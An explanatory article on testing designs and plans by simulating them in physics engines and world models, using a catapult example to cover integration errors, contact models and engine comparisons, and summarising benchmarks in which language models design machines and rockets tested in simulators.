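# Testing plans and designs by simulating them in a physics model

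## The method: propose, simulate, judge

Simulation-based testing means computing what a design or plan would do before anyone builds it or carries it out. A person or a program enters the design or plan into a computer model of the physical world, runs the model and checks whether the outcome meets the goal. Scientists first used computer simulation in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), and it has since spread through the natural sciences and engineering. Simulation lets a designer see how a bridge might collapse without endangering anyone, and test another design the same afternoon.

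### The idea under test

Such a test first becomes possible when an idea is what engineers call a concept. *Concept Generation*, David Ullman's chapter in a textbook on mechanical design, defines a concept as an idea developed far enough that one can evaluate the physical principles governing its behaviour. It may be only a rough sketch or a page of calculations, as long as there is enough detail to model how the thing would perform. *Modelling Technical Systems in the Early Phase* (Albers, Hünemeyer and colleagues, 2023) compared 34 engineering publications and found that their definitions differ and sometimes contradict one another. The definitions share the idea of an early solution with little detail, well short of manufacturing drawings, and 80 percent of the publications advise developing several concepts in parallel.

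For simulation, a concept is an idea of how something could be done that is specific enough to simulate. This is slightly stricter than the usual sense, and some of what engineers call concepts would not qualify. For example, NIST's *Use of Concept*, a glossary page from the US standards institute, includes a stroller with modular compartments and wheels as an example of a design concept. That description names the parts but gives no masses or dimensions, so a program couldn't simulate the stroller rolling off a kerb.

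For example, a catapult might have to throw a ball over a wall into a bin. The wall is 10 metres away and 3 metres high. The bin is 1 metre wide, with its centre 20 metres away and its opening level with the point where the ball leaves the arm. A concept in the strict sense specifies the arm's length and mass, the elastic band's stiffness and the angle at which a stop halts the arm, rather than just saying "use a catapult".

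A candidate is any proposal being tested, which can be a device, a plan or a policy. A plan is a sequence of actions, such as pulling the arm back 40 centimetres, waiting for it to stop shaking, and letting go. A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that chooses a robot's next action from what the robot observes. For example, a robot following a policy might watch where each ball lands and adjust the arm before the next throw.

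### The loop

Whatever the candidate, the test has the same shape:

```
repeat until a candidate passes or time runs out:
    candidate ← propose a new idea, or revise an earlier one
    state     ← describe the starting situation, candidate included
    rollout   ← run the model from that state until a stopping point
    verdict   ← apply the goal test to the rollout
    keep, revise or reject the candidate, according to the verdict
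```

Describing the starting situation takes more work than it sounds. *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning*, by Davis and Marcus, points out that a simulation can start only from a description that is complete at the model's level of detail. If the model includes friction at the catapult's pivot, someone has to supply a number for it.

From the current state, the model then computes the state a short time later, and from that the next, until a stopping condition holds. One run from starting state to end state is called a rollout. In a rollout that ignores air resistance, a ball that leaves the catapult at 45 degrees and 14.0 metres per second passes over the wall at a height of 5 metres and lands 20 metres from the catapult, in the middle of the bin.

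Two kinds of model can run the simulation. A physics engine is a program that computes how objects move using physical laws that programmers wrote in by hand. A world model learns from data, often video, to predict what follows from a situation and an action. *Mind Games*, by Tomer Ullman, Spelke and colleagues, uses billiard balls to compare the options. Simulating the table molecule by molecule would be accurate but far too slow. At the other extreme, many neural networks represent the whole scene as a single long list of numbers and predict the next list from the last. A physics engine falls between these extremes. It divides the scene into a small number of objects with masses, positions and friction, moves them roughly by Newton's laws, and switches to a separate procedure when two of them collide.

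Companies use the name "world model" for rather different products. In World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li sorts them by output: renderers produce pixels, simulators produce the physical state of a scene, and planners produce actions. The distinction matters for testing because a renderer may generate a convincing film of a ball dropping into a bin without explicitly representing the scene in three dimensions, and nobody can read the ball's speed from the film with much confidence.

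The goal test is the rule for deciding whether, or how nearly, a simulated outcome achieves the goal. For the catapult, it might return yes or no, or the distance by which the ball missed, which is more useful for revising the design. If the starting state is uncertain, one can run the model many times from slightly different states. Davis and Marcus describe the standard procedure of estimating a statement's probability as the fraction of runs in which it is true. A catapult that hits the bin in 940 of 1,000 runs has an estimated success rate of 94 percent, provided the runs vary as real throws do.

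An engineer or a planner can propose the candidates. In the older sense of the word, a planner is a program that searches for the candidate that scores best in the model, though Li's planners need only output an action. A simulator can't propose plans by itself, and Davis and Marcus doubt that drawing them at random from the vast space of possible plans is a realistic substitute. People also find proposing harder than judging. Tomer Ullman and colleagues cite experiments in which people had trouble coming up with a hidden object that attracted another object, but judged reasonably well how far it explained the other object's path once they were told about it.

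### Experiment, proof, rule and score

Simulation is one of several ways to find out whether the catapult will work. The obvious alternative is to build it and fire it.

Philosophers have argued for decades over how deep that difference goes. Experimenters, like simulators, often work on stand-ins. A half-size catapult in a laboratory is a real object, but somebody must still argue that the result applies to the full-size one. This counts against a common view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from Gilbert and Troitzsch, that an experimenter controls the actual object of interest while a simulator experiments on a model of it. Experiments also don't always provide better evidence. The philosopher Parke argues that whether an experiment supports stronger inferences than a simulation depends on the case. The encyclopedia gives the example of the solar system, where a simulation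 built on the best celestial mechanics represents the planets' orbits better than any experiment might.

A simulation can surprise its makers with a consequence of what went into it, but it can't show the effect of a force that was left out. When a team fires a real catapult, air resistance acts on the ball whether or not anyone thought of it. In a physics engine, it acts only if somebody wrote it in, and in a world model, only if the training data conveyed it.

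A formal proof also differs from a simulation because it covers every case at once. Without air, a ball launched at speed *v* and angle *θ* lands at a distance of *v*² sin(2*θ*)/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The sine never exceeds 1, so no ball slower than about 13.8 metres per second can reach the near edge of the bin at any angle. A thousand failed rollouts at 13 metres per second would suggest this but not prove it. Symons and Alvarado, in an argument that the encyclopedia summarises, allow that mathematics alone may justify trust in a computer-assisted proof. It cannot justify trust in a simulation, which also depends on approximations, calibration and programming choices that each need support from experience. The catapult proof still applies only to the equation, which leaves out air resistance, as the rollout did.

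Sometimes a general rule can answer the question without a simulation. Davis and Marcus imagine several objects in a closed box that someone shakes violently. Simulating all the collisions is laborious, and each added object makes it more so. But the rule that things in a closed container stay there is enough to show that the objects are still in the box. Similarly, if the wall in front of the catapult reached the ceiling and both side walls, nobody would need to simulate a throw to know that it couldn't go over the wall.

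A learned score also rates a design without predicting the events that lead to the outcome. Suppose a neural network has trained on the dimensions of ten thousand catapults, each labeled by whether it hit the bin. Given a new design, the network returns only a score, such as 0.8. It doesn't predict the flight, so a designer can't tell whether the shot is more likely to hit the wall or land at the wrong distance. Such a score can still be more accurate than a simulation. Davis and Marcus give the example of an observer predicting where a baseball pitcher's throw will go. If the observer simulates the throw from rough estimates of the ball's speed and angle, the ball will seem unlikely to arrive near the batter. The observer will do better by relying on the pitcher's known accuracy. World models learn from data, as the score does, but they predict the states between the start and the outcome,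 so they count as simulation here.

### From Craik's small-scale models to world models

The psychologist Kenneth Craik described most of this scheme before there were digital computers to run it on. *The Nature of Explanation* (Craik, 1943) divides prediction into three steps: translating an external process into symbols, deriving other symbols from them by reasoning, and translating the result back into external events, as when a builder follows a design. Machines could do this too, and Craik's examples include Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations as the tide does, and the model of the liner *Queen Mary* that its designers tested in a tank. On Craik's account, a model is useful because it is cheaper, faster or more convenient than the thing it represents.

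Craik's bolder proposal was that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions in its head could try out alternatives, choose the best and react to situations before they arose. This is the loop described above, run by a nervous system instead of a computer. Psychologists still dispute whether people actually reason about physical things by simulating them.

Early AI researchers took up the idea enthusiastically. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it through SHRDLU, a late-1960s program that answered questions about a simulated tabletop of blocks, to the late 1980s, when the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave up on such models and declared that "the world is its own best model". Hand-built models had not coped with realistic settings, but learned models later revived the idea. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber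 published "World Models", in which a program practised inside its own learned model of a video game instead of in the game. *世界模型* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), traces the idea from Craik through that paper to the many systems released in 2026. They include H-JEPA, a world model from Yann LeCun's company AMI Labs, which raised the success rate of planning in a simulated maze from 18 to 73 percent.

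Some of these systems now run the entire loop. Google DeepMind's Genie 4 generates an explorable world as video. Google opened it to AI Ultra subscribers in November 2026 through an experimental service. According to a Japanese report on the release, Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始* (2026), a second model from Google's Gemini family watches the scene, splits a goal into steps, judges from the generated video whether each step has succeeded, and revises the plan. PAN 2, an open model from a university in Abu Dhabi, takes a scene and a written action and returns a video of what may happen next. Its makers say it is meant to let people and programs ask "What happens if I do this?" before they act (WAM, *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events*, 2026). Google still lists complex physical interactions among Genie 4's open problems, and a test of a catapult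 depends mainly on those interactions.

### Where the verdict can go wrong

Craik also noted that any working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates. A simulated test can go wrong in four places: the model, the starting data, the goal test and the search.

The catapult's model leaves out air resistance, so a real tennis ball launched at 45 degrees and 14 metres per second would clear the wall but fall several metres short of the bin. Engineers verify a model by checking whether the program's output is close to the true solution of its equations, and validate it by checking whether those equations describe the real system well enough for the purpose. Both checks are needed. Davis and Marcus report an evaluation in which all seven physics engines tested gave obviously wrong answers to some simple problems about solid objects.

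Even with a perfect model, inaccurate starting data could make the prediction wrong. A launch 2 percent faster or slower than intended lands about 80 centimetres from the centre of the bin, and the bin extends only 50 centimetres either way. An elastic band that has sat in the sun could easily change the launch speed by that much.

The goal test can be wrong even when every number in the rollout is right. A rule that checks only whether the ball was ever between 19.5 and 20.5 metres from the catapult will pass a ball that flies high over the bin. If the rollout stops at first contact, a rule that also checks height will still pass a ball that drops in and bounces out.

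The search is the least obvious of the four. If every candidate fails, perhaps nobody proposed the right one. The search can also select a bad design that scores well only because the model is flawed. David Ullman advises designers that one idea is probably poor, while twenty may include a good one, which is sound advice for generating ideas. But if a flaw in the model makes certain bad catapults look excellent, twenty candidates are also more likely than one to include such a catapult, and a planner that tries a million and keeps the top scorer is even more likely to choose one.

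## How a Newtonian simulator computes an outcome

A physics engine computes a rollout as a long series of small time steps, and how it computes each step can determine whether a simulated ball lands in the bin. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example here uses a smaller catapult that throws at 45 degrees and 9.9 metres per second towards a bin half a metre wide, centred 10 metres away, with a 2-metre wall halfway.

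### State, force and the time step

The state is the list of numbers the program needs to compute what happens next. For a ball treated as a single point, these are its position and velocity. For a body that can turn, the state also includes orientation and angular momentum, as Boeing explains in *Design of a Physics Abstraction Layer* (2009), a thesis on testing robot controllers in simulation.

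The simulator uses Newton's second law, *F* = *ma*, to calculate how forces change the ball's state. Dividing the force on the ball by its mass gives its acceleration, the rate at which its velocity changes. Without air, gravity is the only force on the ball in flight, so its upward velocity falls by 9.81 metres per second every second and its horizontal velocity stays the same.

A computer can't follow the velocity through every instant. It advances by a time step, written Δt, and treats the velocity as constant in between. The simplest rule, the explicit Euler method, uses the values from the start of the step:

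```
new position = old position + old velocity × Δt
new velocity = old velocity + (force / mass) × Δt
```

The ball leaves the catapult rising at 7.00 metres per second. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, it is 7 centimetres up after one step and rising at 6.90 metres per second. It lands after about 140 more steps. Gravity slows the rise during each step, but the rule uses the speed at the start of the step. The simulated ball therefore flies a little too high, stays up one step too long and lands 7 centimetres too far away. With a step of 0.1 seconds, it lands 70 centimetres too far away, and a throw that should hit the middle of the bin goes over it.

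The symplectic Euler method swaps the two lines, so that the position update uses the new velocity:

```
new velocity = old velocity + (force / mass) × Δt
new position = old position + new velocity × Δt
```

The swap only reverses the error for the ball, so the throw falls 7 centimetres short, but it matters much more for anything that swings. Davis and Marcus describe how a pendulum simulated with plain Euler swings higher each time until it goes over the top, without being pushed.

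For a pendulum of length *L* making small swings, let *θ* be its angle and *w* its angular speed. Gravity changes *w* at the rate −(*g*/*L*)*θ*, and the energy is proportional to *w*² + (*g*/*L*)*θ*². One explicit step replaces *θ* with *θ* + *w*Δt, and *w* with *w* − (*g*/*L*)*θ*Δt. When these new values are put into the energy formula, the cross terms cancel, leaving the old energy multiplied by 1 + (*g*/*L*)Δt². That factor is greater than 1 at any position of the bob and for any step size, so every step adds energy, though smaller steps make it grow more slowly. For a 1-metre pendulum and a step of 0.01 seconds, the energy grows by about 10 percent a second and doubles about every 7 seconds.

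With the symplectic rule, the quantity *w*² + (*g*/*L*)*θ*² − (*g*/*L*)*θw*Δt stays exactly constant. Its last term is small and alternates in sign as the pendulum swings, so the energy of the same pendulum varies by about 1.6 percent either way but never drifts. The rule needs no extra computation, and most simulation frameworks use it, according to *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026). More elaborate methods, such as Runge-Kutta, evaluate the forces several times per step and are far more accurate for smooth motion, but they lose much of that advantage when objects collide and velocities jump.

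### From one throw to a success rate

The catapult passes its test if the simulator leaves out air resistance. At 45 degrees the range is *v*²/*g*, or 9.99 metres, and the ball is 2.5 metres up at the midpoint, half a metre above the wall.

No real catapult throws at exactly the same speed each time, though. The range grows with the square of the speed, so a 1 percent error in speed moves the landing point by 2 percent, or 20 centimetres. An error of a whole degree in the angle shortens the throw by only 6 millimetres, because the range is greatest at 45 degrees and barely changes nearby. Improving the elastic band would therefore do more for this catapult's reliability than improving the stop that sets the angle.

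Suppose that the speed varies from throw to throw along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percent. The success rate then comes from repeating the rollout with randomly drawn speeds, a procedure known as the Monte Carlo method:

```
hits ← 0
repeat N times:
    speed ← random draw, mean 9.9 m/s, standard deviation 0.099 m/s
    run the rollout at that speed
    if the ball clears the wall and lands 9.75 to 10.25 m away:
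        hits ← hits + 1
success rate ← hits / N
```

About 79 percent of the throws land in the bin. Here the answer can be checked with a formula. The edges of the bin are 0.25 metres from its centre and the landing points have a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, so the edges are 1.25 standard deviations from the centre, and 79 percent of a bell curve lies within that distance of its middle. When the angle, the pivot friction and the bounce off the rim also vary, there is usually no such formula, but the procedure stays the same.

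The estimate has a sampling error, typically about 4 percentage points with 100 rollouts and 0.4 with 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts, and a failure that happens once in a million throws will probably not appear in either sample. The assumed spread matters more than the number of rollouts. If the band's speed varied by 2 percent instead of 1, the success rate would be 47 percent, and running more rollouts at 1 percent would not correct the estimate.

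### What air does to the verdict

The simulated ball has so far flown through a vacuum. Air drag on a ball is roughly ½*ρCAv*², where *ρ* is the density of the air, *A* the ball's cross-section, *v* its speed and *C* a drag coefficient, about 0.55 for a tennis ball. Adding drag takes one more line in the force calculation. At launch, drag slows a tennis ball by about 2 metres per second every second, about a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity.

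The ball still clears the wall, at a height of about 2.3 metres, but lands 8.7 metres away, more than a metre in front of the bin. The success rate falls from 79 percent to practically zero. Running a million rollouts without air would only have made the 79 percent estimate more precise.

Leaving out air is an idealization, a deliberate simplification, and whether it matters depends on the question. A steel ball of the same size weighs about twenty times as much as a tennis ball, so drag shortens its flight by only 6 or 7 centimetres. It still lands in the bin, and the simpler model correctly predicts the result of a well-aimed throw. For the tennis ball, the model with drag can also be used to correct the launch speed. At about 10.8 metres per second the ball reaches the centre of the bin, and about 86 percent of throws succeed with the same 1 percent spread. This rate is higher than in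 a vacuum because drag slows fast throws more than slow ones, which brings the landing points closer together.

The result now depends on the drag coefficient, and a 10 percent error in it moves the landing point by about 11 centimetres, nearly half the margin. Davis and Marcus argue that no algorithm can be relied on to pick an efficient idealization for an arbitrary problem. Their example is a weight on a string. A typical engine models the string as a maximum distance between its two ends. That works while the string is taut or slack, but few if any engines support the tangles, twists and knots that can form in a real string. The catapult's elastic band could also tangle, twist or knot.

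An engine may also include an effect that its user didn't ask for. When Boeing dropped a sphere in seven engines, the position error in Newton Game Dynamics was more than 40 times that of symplectic Euler. The engine damped velocities by design, so the sphere fell much as a very smooth object would fall through air.

### Contact and friction

A simple formula gives the force of gravity, but contact forces are harder to compute. When the ball rests on the floor of the bin, the floor pushes up just hard enough to stop it sinking in, and the program has to calculate that force. In reality, the push comes from atoms repelling each other, and friction comes from microscopic bumps that stick and interlock. Beker and colleagues call a direct simulation of these processes intractable at the scale of a robot. Physics engines instead use rules that reproduce the overall effect.

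*Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual rules for contact. Under the Signorini condition, solid objects don't overlap, and a contact force can only push, and only where surfaces touch. Coulomb's law limits friction to the force pressing the surfaces together multiplied by a fixed friction coefficient. When something slides, friction reaches that limit and points directly against the motion. For example, a 1-kilogram box on a table with a friction coefficient of 0.4 can resist a sideways push of up to 3.9 newtons, so it stays still under a push of 3 newtons and slides under a push of 5.

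Computing the contact forces is easy for one box. With ten contacts, each one may stick, slide or separate, which makes 59,049 combinations, and the force at any contact can depend on the forces at all the others. Beker and colleagues report that no known algorithm for the exact problem is guaranteed to run in a manageable time as the number of contacts grows. Training a robot's policy by trial and error can take billions of simulated steps, so most engines change the contact rules slightly to get a problem they can solve quickly.

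These changes have visible effects. Coulomb's limit on friction is the same in every direction, so the permitted forces form a round cone. Some engines, including PhysX and ODE, replace the cone with a pyramid, whose flat sides make the limit vary with direction. When Le Lidec and colleagues slid a simulated cube straight ahead under this rule, it drifted to one side. Another common simplification drops a term that keeps sliding and lifting separate, so a box pushed across a table rises off it, and the effect grows with sliding speed. In their tests, the cube began to bounce and lost energy at the wrong rate, while a solver that kept the exact rules closely matched the energy loss calculated by hand. The error in the cube's path was proportional to the time step, so a shorter step reduces it.

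MuJoCo and Drake, two engines widely used in robotics, also make contacts slightly soft. This guarantees a single solution, but objects sink into each other a little and static friction disappears. In an example from Beker and colleagues, a pen held between two fingers slides slowly downward however hard the fingers press. A catapult with a trigger that relies on friction to hold back the arm might gradually slip loose in such an engine but work when built.

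Even the exact rules do not always determine every force. If a rigid catapult stands still on four feet, many ways of dividing its weight among them would keep it still. An engine returns one of these, and which one depends on its solver. The choice does not affect where the ball goes, but it matters a great deal to an engineer using the load on one foot to judge whether that foot will break.

Game engines also take cruder shortcuts. Tomer Ullman and colleagues describe engines that check for collisions using a simple box around each object instead of its true shape. In such an engine, an L-shaped block can rest on a ledge that a real one would topple off.

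### Collisions between time steps

A simulator can apply its contact rules only if it detects the contact. Davis and Marcus imagine holding one compact disc flat in the air and dropping another onto it from a metre above. The falling disc hits the other at about 4.5 metres per second. A disc is only 1.2 millimetres thick, so with a time step of 1 millisecond the falling disc can be entirely above the other at one step and entirely below it at the next. The program checks for overlap at both steps, finds none, and simulates the disc falling on to the floor. They calculate that the step must be no longer than about a third of a millisecond to guarantee that the program detects the collision.

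Shorter steps slow down the whole rollout, including the long stretches in which nothing touches. Boeing describes two alternatives. An engine can test a step in advance and halve it if objects would overlap, or it can estimate the time of the next impact from the current speeds and jump to that moment. That time can be hard to estimate accurately for objects that tumble in flight.

In Boeing's own test, 64 small spheres fell into a hollow upside-down pyramid. At 100 steps per second, three of the seven engines let spheres through the walls, although in two cases the cause may have been how the test software passed on the pyramid's shape. At 15 steps per second, the engine Bullet failed too, while True Axis still held the spheres at 5 steps per second. Firing the catapult's ball into a thin-walled bin would test an engine in much the same way.

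### Seven engines and a robot submarine

These tests come from a comparison of physics engines that Adrian Boeing and Thomas Bräunl published in 2007, which Boeing's thesis describes at length. The comparison covered falling, bouncing, friction, linked chains, collisions and stacking, and no engine was best at everything. True Axis, for example, had the most accurate bounces but the least accurate friction. Someone choosing an engine for the catapult would have to decide whether accuracy mattered more for the slide along the arm or the bounce in the bin.

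All seven engines failed one test, predicting that three spheres dropped exactly on top of one another would stay stacked. This is mathematically correct, because with the centres perfectly aligned no force pushes any sphere sideways, but a real stack is always slightly misaligned and falls. Boeing attributes the failure to the lack of random noise in the engines. The Monte Carlo procedure can supply this noise. If every rollout shifts each sphere by a random fraction of a millimetre, the stack should collapse almost every time, though where the spheres roll would remain hard to predict.

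Engines can also produce different results for a whole course of action. In an experiment from Boeing and Bräunl's *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap* (2012), the same robot submarine took radically different paths in three simulators as it tried to follow a wall. Davis and Marcus note that all three simulators used accepted methods for fluids.

Boeing's thesis describes a test of this kind. The submarine measures its distance from the wall by sonar and adjusts its motors to stay 1 metre away. Boeing tuned the controller in one simulator and then ran it in three set-ups. Two of them, in PhysX and Newton Game Dynamics, applied drag and lift directly to the hull and left out the wall's effect on the water. The third, also in PhysX, represented the water as particles, which do respond to the wall but can bunch up in front of the hull and push it unrealistically. Feedback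 probably made the disagreement worse, because a small difference in position changes the sonar reading, which changes the steering and then the position again. The catapult's ball has no such loop, so a small error in the forces usually stays small until something bounces.

Boeing and Bräunl ran each candidate controller in several simulators at once and favoured those that worked in all of them. This makes it harder for a controller to succeed by relying on one engine's errors, but it can't expose an error that all the engines share, such as the one with the stacked spheres.

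### What newer engines have improved

Contact solvers have improved considerably since those tests. Two of the engines that Beker and colleagues survey, Simple and Kamino, are designed to satisfy the exact contact rules. They take a step towards solving the simplified problem, use the result to calculate the missing correction, add it to the problem and repeat. If the answer stops changing, it satisfies the exact rules, so a sliding box stays on the table and a pen stays between the fingers, but the answer isn't guaranteed to stop changing. The tutorial recommends exact methods for grasping and handling objects, and the faster, softened ones for training that needs huge numbers of rollouts.

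Simulators have also become faster. Kamino and MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, run large batches of simulations in parallel, which suits Monte Carlo testing because the rollouts don't depend on one another. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) presents an engine that predicts how objects would move without contact, then calculates a correcting force directly from how far that motion breaks the contact rules, which avoids the repeated solving. MuJoCo Warp users can substitute it for their existing contact solver.

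Some of the old weaknesses remain. A better solver can't make up for wrong information about where two objects touch, and Beker and colleagues cite a comparison of eight methods for finding contact points in which none was right in every case. *CLASH* (2026), a paper on learning collisions from simulated and real data, lists overlapping objects and misdirected friction among the problems caused by the usual shortcuts. It treats the engine's prediction of what happens after an impact as a useful first approximation, to be corrected with real measurements. For the catapult, those measurements could come from filming a few balls as they hit the rim of the bin.

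## Machines and structures designed by language models and tested in physics engines

Language models, which are neural networks trained to generate text and code, can propose designs for machines such as catapults, which can then be tested in a physics engine. They can also revise a design based on the simulated result.

### Answering a question by simulating it

*Mind's Eye* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022), an early system that combined language models with a physics engine, answered questions but did not design anything. Liu, Wei and colleagues gave language models textbook problems, such as which of two baseballs lands first if one is heavier and both drop from the same height. GPT-3, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, answered that the heavier ball would land first.

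In Mind's Eye, a smaller language model first translates the question into a scene file for the engine MuJoCo. The question gives no numbers, so the file uses 10 for the greater mass and 1 for the smaller. MuJoCo runs the scene, and a program turns the outcome into a one-sentence hint, for example that both balls take the same time to land. The large model then answers the question with the hint included in its prompt.

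On about 3,900 questions covering collisions, friction, slopes and other simple scenes, the hints raised GPT-3's accuracy from 24 to 52 percent. With five worked examples in the prompt, the hints raised accuracy from 38 to 84 percent. When the hints stated the wrong outcome, that accuracy fell back to 40 percent, so the gain came from the simulated result, not the extra text.

But MuJoCo also generated the answer key, so the experiment shows that GPT-3 could use a simulation but doesn't test whether the simulation was right. The baseball hint, for example, holds only in a vacuum, because in air the heavier of two balls of the same size lands slightly earlier.

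### Writing down a machine

Designing a machine is harder for a language model, because it has to specify where every part goes. Two sets of tests from October 2025 measure this ability in Besiege, a video game in which players build machines from ready-made parts. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, introduced BesiegeField, which offers 27 kinds of part, including logs, hinges, wheels, springs and counterweights. A design is a list in which each new part attaches to a particular face of an earlier one. In simplified form, a catapult planned by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro looks like this:

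```
0  starting block
1  log                   on the left side of 0
2  log                   on the right side of 0
3  small wooden block    on top of 0
4  rotating block        on top of 3
5  log (throwing arm)    on the rotating part of 4
6  container             at the far end of 5, opening upwards
7  boulder               inside 6
```

The game's own files instead give coordinates and a rotation for every part, and a small error in either can leave two parts unconnected. When Zhang and colleagues asked five models for designs in this format, three produced no readable files in eight attempts.

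*BuildArena* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) allows only six kinds of part: a wooden block, a powered wheel, a water cannon, a torch, a brace and a winch. The language model builds by issuing one command at a time. A geometry program checks each command, rejects any that would make two parts overlap, and describes the structure so far. The positions it calculated for a 49-part machine matched the game's to within about a millionth of a block's width.

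Separate copies of the same language model plan the structure, review the plan and issue the commands. Dividing the work this way helped at least one model, ByteDance's Seed-1.6. When a single copy did everything, 45 percent of its commands were invalid, and the success rate on the easiest bridge fell from 45 to 23 percent.

### What the engine measures, and how often designs pass

In BesiegeField, the engine measures how far a car drives or how far a catapult throws its boulder. Other tasks involve lifting, jumping, flying, carrying a stone and connecting gears. Each machine settles under gravity, and then a fixed schedule switches on its motors, so steering can't make up for a bad structure. A wall around the catapult stops it from scoring by carrying the boulder forward.

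BuildArena has three tasks, each with easy, medium and hard levels. A vehicle must drive to a target, carrying a loose load on top at the higher levels. A bridge must span a gap 5, 10 or 20 block-widths wide, while the physics engine steadily increases the weight of a load at its centre until the load sinks into the gap. A rocket engine must produce more thrust than its own weight, and at the higher levels a whole aircraft must take off. The table gives the percentage of 64 runs that passed at each level.

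| Language model | Vehicle | Bridge | Rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78, 23, 27 | 86, 59, 11 | 95, 11, 17 |
| Grok-4 | 25, 0, 9 | 47, 16, 0 | 31, 31, 3 |
| Seed-1.6 | 6, 5, 8 | 45, 9, 3 | 6, 0, 0 |
| GPT-4o | 9, 2, 8 | 41, 0, 0 | 8, 3, 0 |
| Claude-4 | 17, 5, 16 | 8, 2, 0 | 11, 2, 0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 13, 0, 2 | 30, 5, 0 | 6, 3, 0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 6, 0, 2 | 25, 0, 0 | 11, 0, 0 |
| Qwen-3 | 11, 2, 5 | 13, 5, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
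| Gemini-2.0 | 2, 2, 2 | 23, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (added in 2026) | 13, 3, 13 | 36, 11, 0 | 11, 0, 0 |

The rockets fail so often partly because the torch must be placed precisely. A water cannon pushes with a force of 1.6 units, which is too little to lift a cannon, a torch and a wooden block, since together they weigh 2.8. If the torch heats the cannon, the cannon fires steam and pushes 8.6 times as hard, which is easily enough. The torch heats only a sphere 0.3 block-widths in radius, so if it is slightly out of place, the rocket stays on the ground.

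Some of BesiegeField's tasks were much easier than others. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's lifting machines succeeded in 9.8 of 10 trials on average, but its flying machines flew only about an eighth as high as an experienced player's.

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, September 2025) presented EngDesign, a set of 101 design tasks in nine fields of engineering, including structures, robotics, control systems and computer chips. Each task has its own test program, often built on software that engineers already use, such as circuit simulators and finite-element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces to calculate its stresses. A partly successful design, such as a controller that is stable but too slow, can earn partial credit.

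OpenAI's o3 had the best overall pass rate, at 34 percent. The highest rate any model reached was 69 percent in robotics, 50 percent in structures and 29 percent in mechanical systems. No model passed any of the five analog circuit tasks, although the benchmark includes a working reference design for each.

Nearly all these rates come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what newer models can build. A 2026 revision of the BesiegeField paper adds OpenAI's coding agent Codex 5.5. Codex's best car travelled 48.6 units, against 41.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but its best catapult scored 6.6, against 18.2 for Gemini's.

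### A good plan with a part in the wrong place

The most common errors in BuildArena were placing a part where it would overlap another and attaching a part to a face already in use. Both suggest that the models lost track of the structure as it grew. Zhang and colleagues tested this directly by giving models the written lists for faulty machines and asking which parts overlapped. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 42 percent of the overlapping pairs, and Claude Opus 4 found 4 percent.

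Designs in BesiegeField also failed because parts faced the wrong way, supports were missing or the mechanism could not work. Often the plan was sound but the model assembled the parts incorrectly. One of Gemini's catapults failed to throw its boulder because the container was in the wrong place, and it worked after the researchers moved the container slightly by hand. When other models received Gemini's written plans, their machines looked more like catapults but still had misplaced parts.

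Showing a language model an example can make its own designs worse. When Xia and colleagues showed GPT-5 a very strong bridge before asking it to design one, its success rate on the narrowest gap fell from 86 to 66 percent. They suggest that the model imitated the example instead of working out its own design.

### Filtering, feedback and training

Simulation results can help a language model in three ways. They can identify the best of several finished designs, give the model feedback for a revision, and serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error that makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

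Filtering works only if some of the proposals are good. To check this, Zhang and colleagues generated random but valid machines, made random changes to them and used the engine to select the best. The best throw scored 5.7, less than a third of Gemini's best.

Feedback can improve a design beyond anything in the first batch, but how much it helps depends on what it includes. In the catapult task, Gemini's designs averaged 9.7 when it was given only their scores, and 15.7 when it was also given the boulder's path, any broken parts and other measurements it requested. Four of the six models tested did better with the fuller feedback, while o3 and Doubao Seed 1.6 did slightly worse.

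Xia and colleagues gave Seed-1.6 simulation results for 18 bridges that had failed at the easiest level. Thirteen passed after one revision and all 18 after four. Feedback barely helped with medium-level rockets, even though another program analysed each failed flight and suggested improvements. Three models that had never succeeded then passed in at most 2 of 64 runs in any round. Feedback probably helped more with bridges because a weak bridge gets stronger with each added brace, while a rocket with a cold engine gains nothing until the torch is in the right place.

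In the BesiegeField study, human novices often responded to feedback on a failing machine by switching to a different mechanism, while the language models tended to keep adjusting the one they had.

*LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025) tested all three uses on the same two rocket-design problems. The language model chose a commercial motor and set the dimensions, materials, fins, parachutes and launch angle. The flight simulator RocketPy then calculated the flight. In one task the rocket had to reach an altitude of 3,048 metres, and in the other it had to land on a target more than 5 kilometres away. The score, out of 100, also depended on cost, how gently the rocket landed and whether it stayed intact.

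An expert with several years of experience in university rocketry competitions had ten attempts at each task, with the same feedback as the models. The table compares the expert's results with those of the leading general-purpose model for each task and a smaller model that Simonds trained on the simulator's scores.

| How the simulator was used | Altitude score | Landing score |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring only (average of ten designs) | 62 (Claude 3.7) | 31 (o1) |
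| Filtering (best of ten designs) | 70 (Claude 3.7) | 60 (o1) |
| Feedback over about ten rounds (best of three runs) | 75 (Claude 3.7) | 72 (o1) |
| Feedback to the human expert | 77 | 92 |
| Training reward | 80 (Qwen 2.5 7B) | 96 (Qwen 2.5 7B) |

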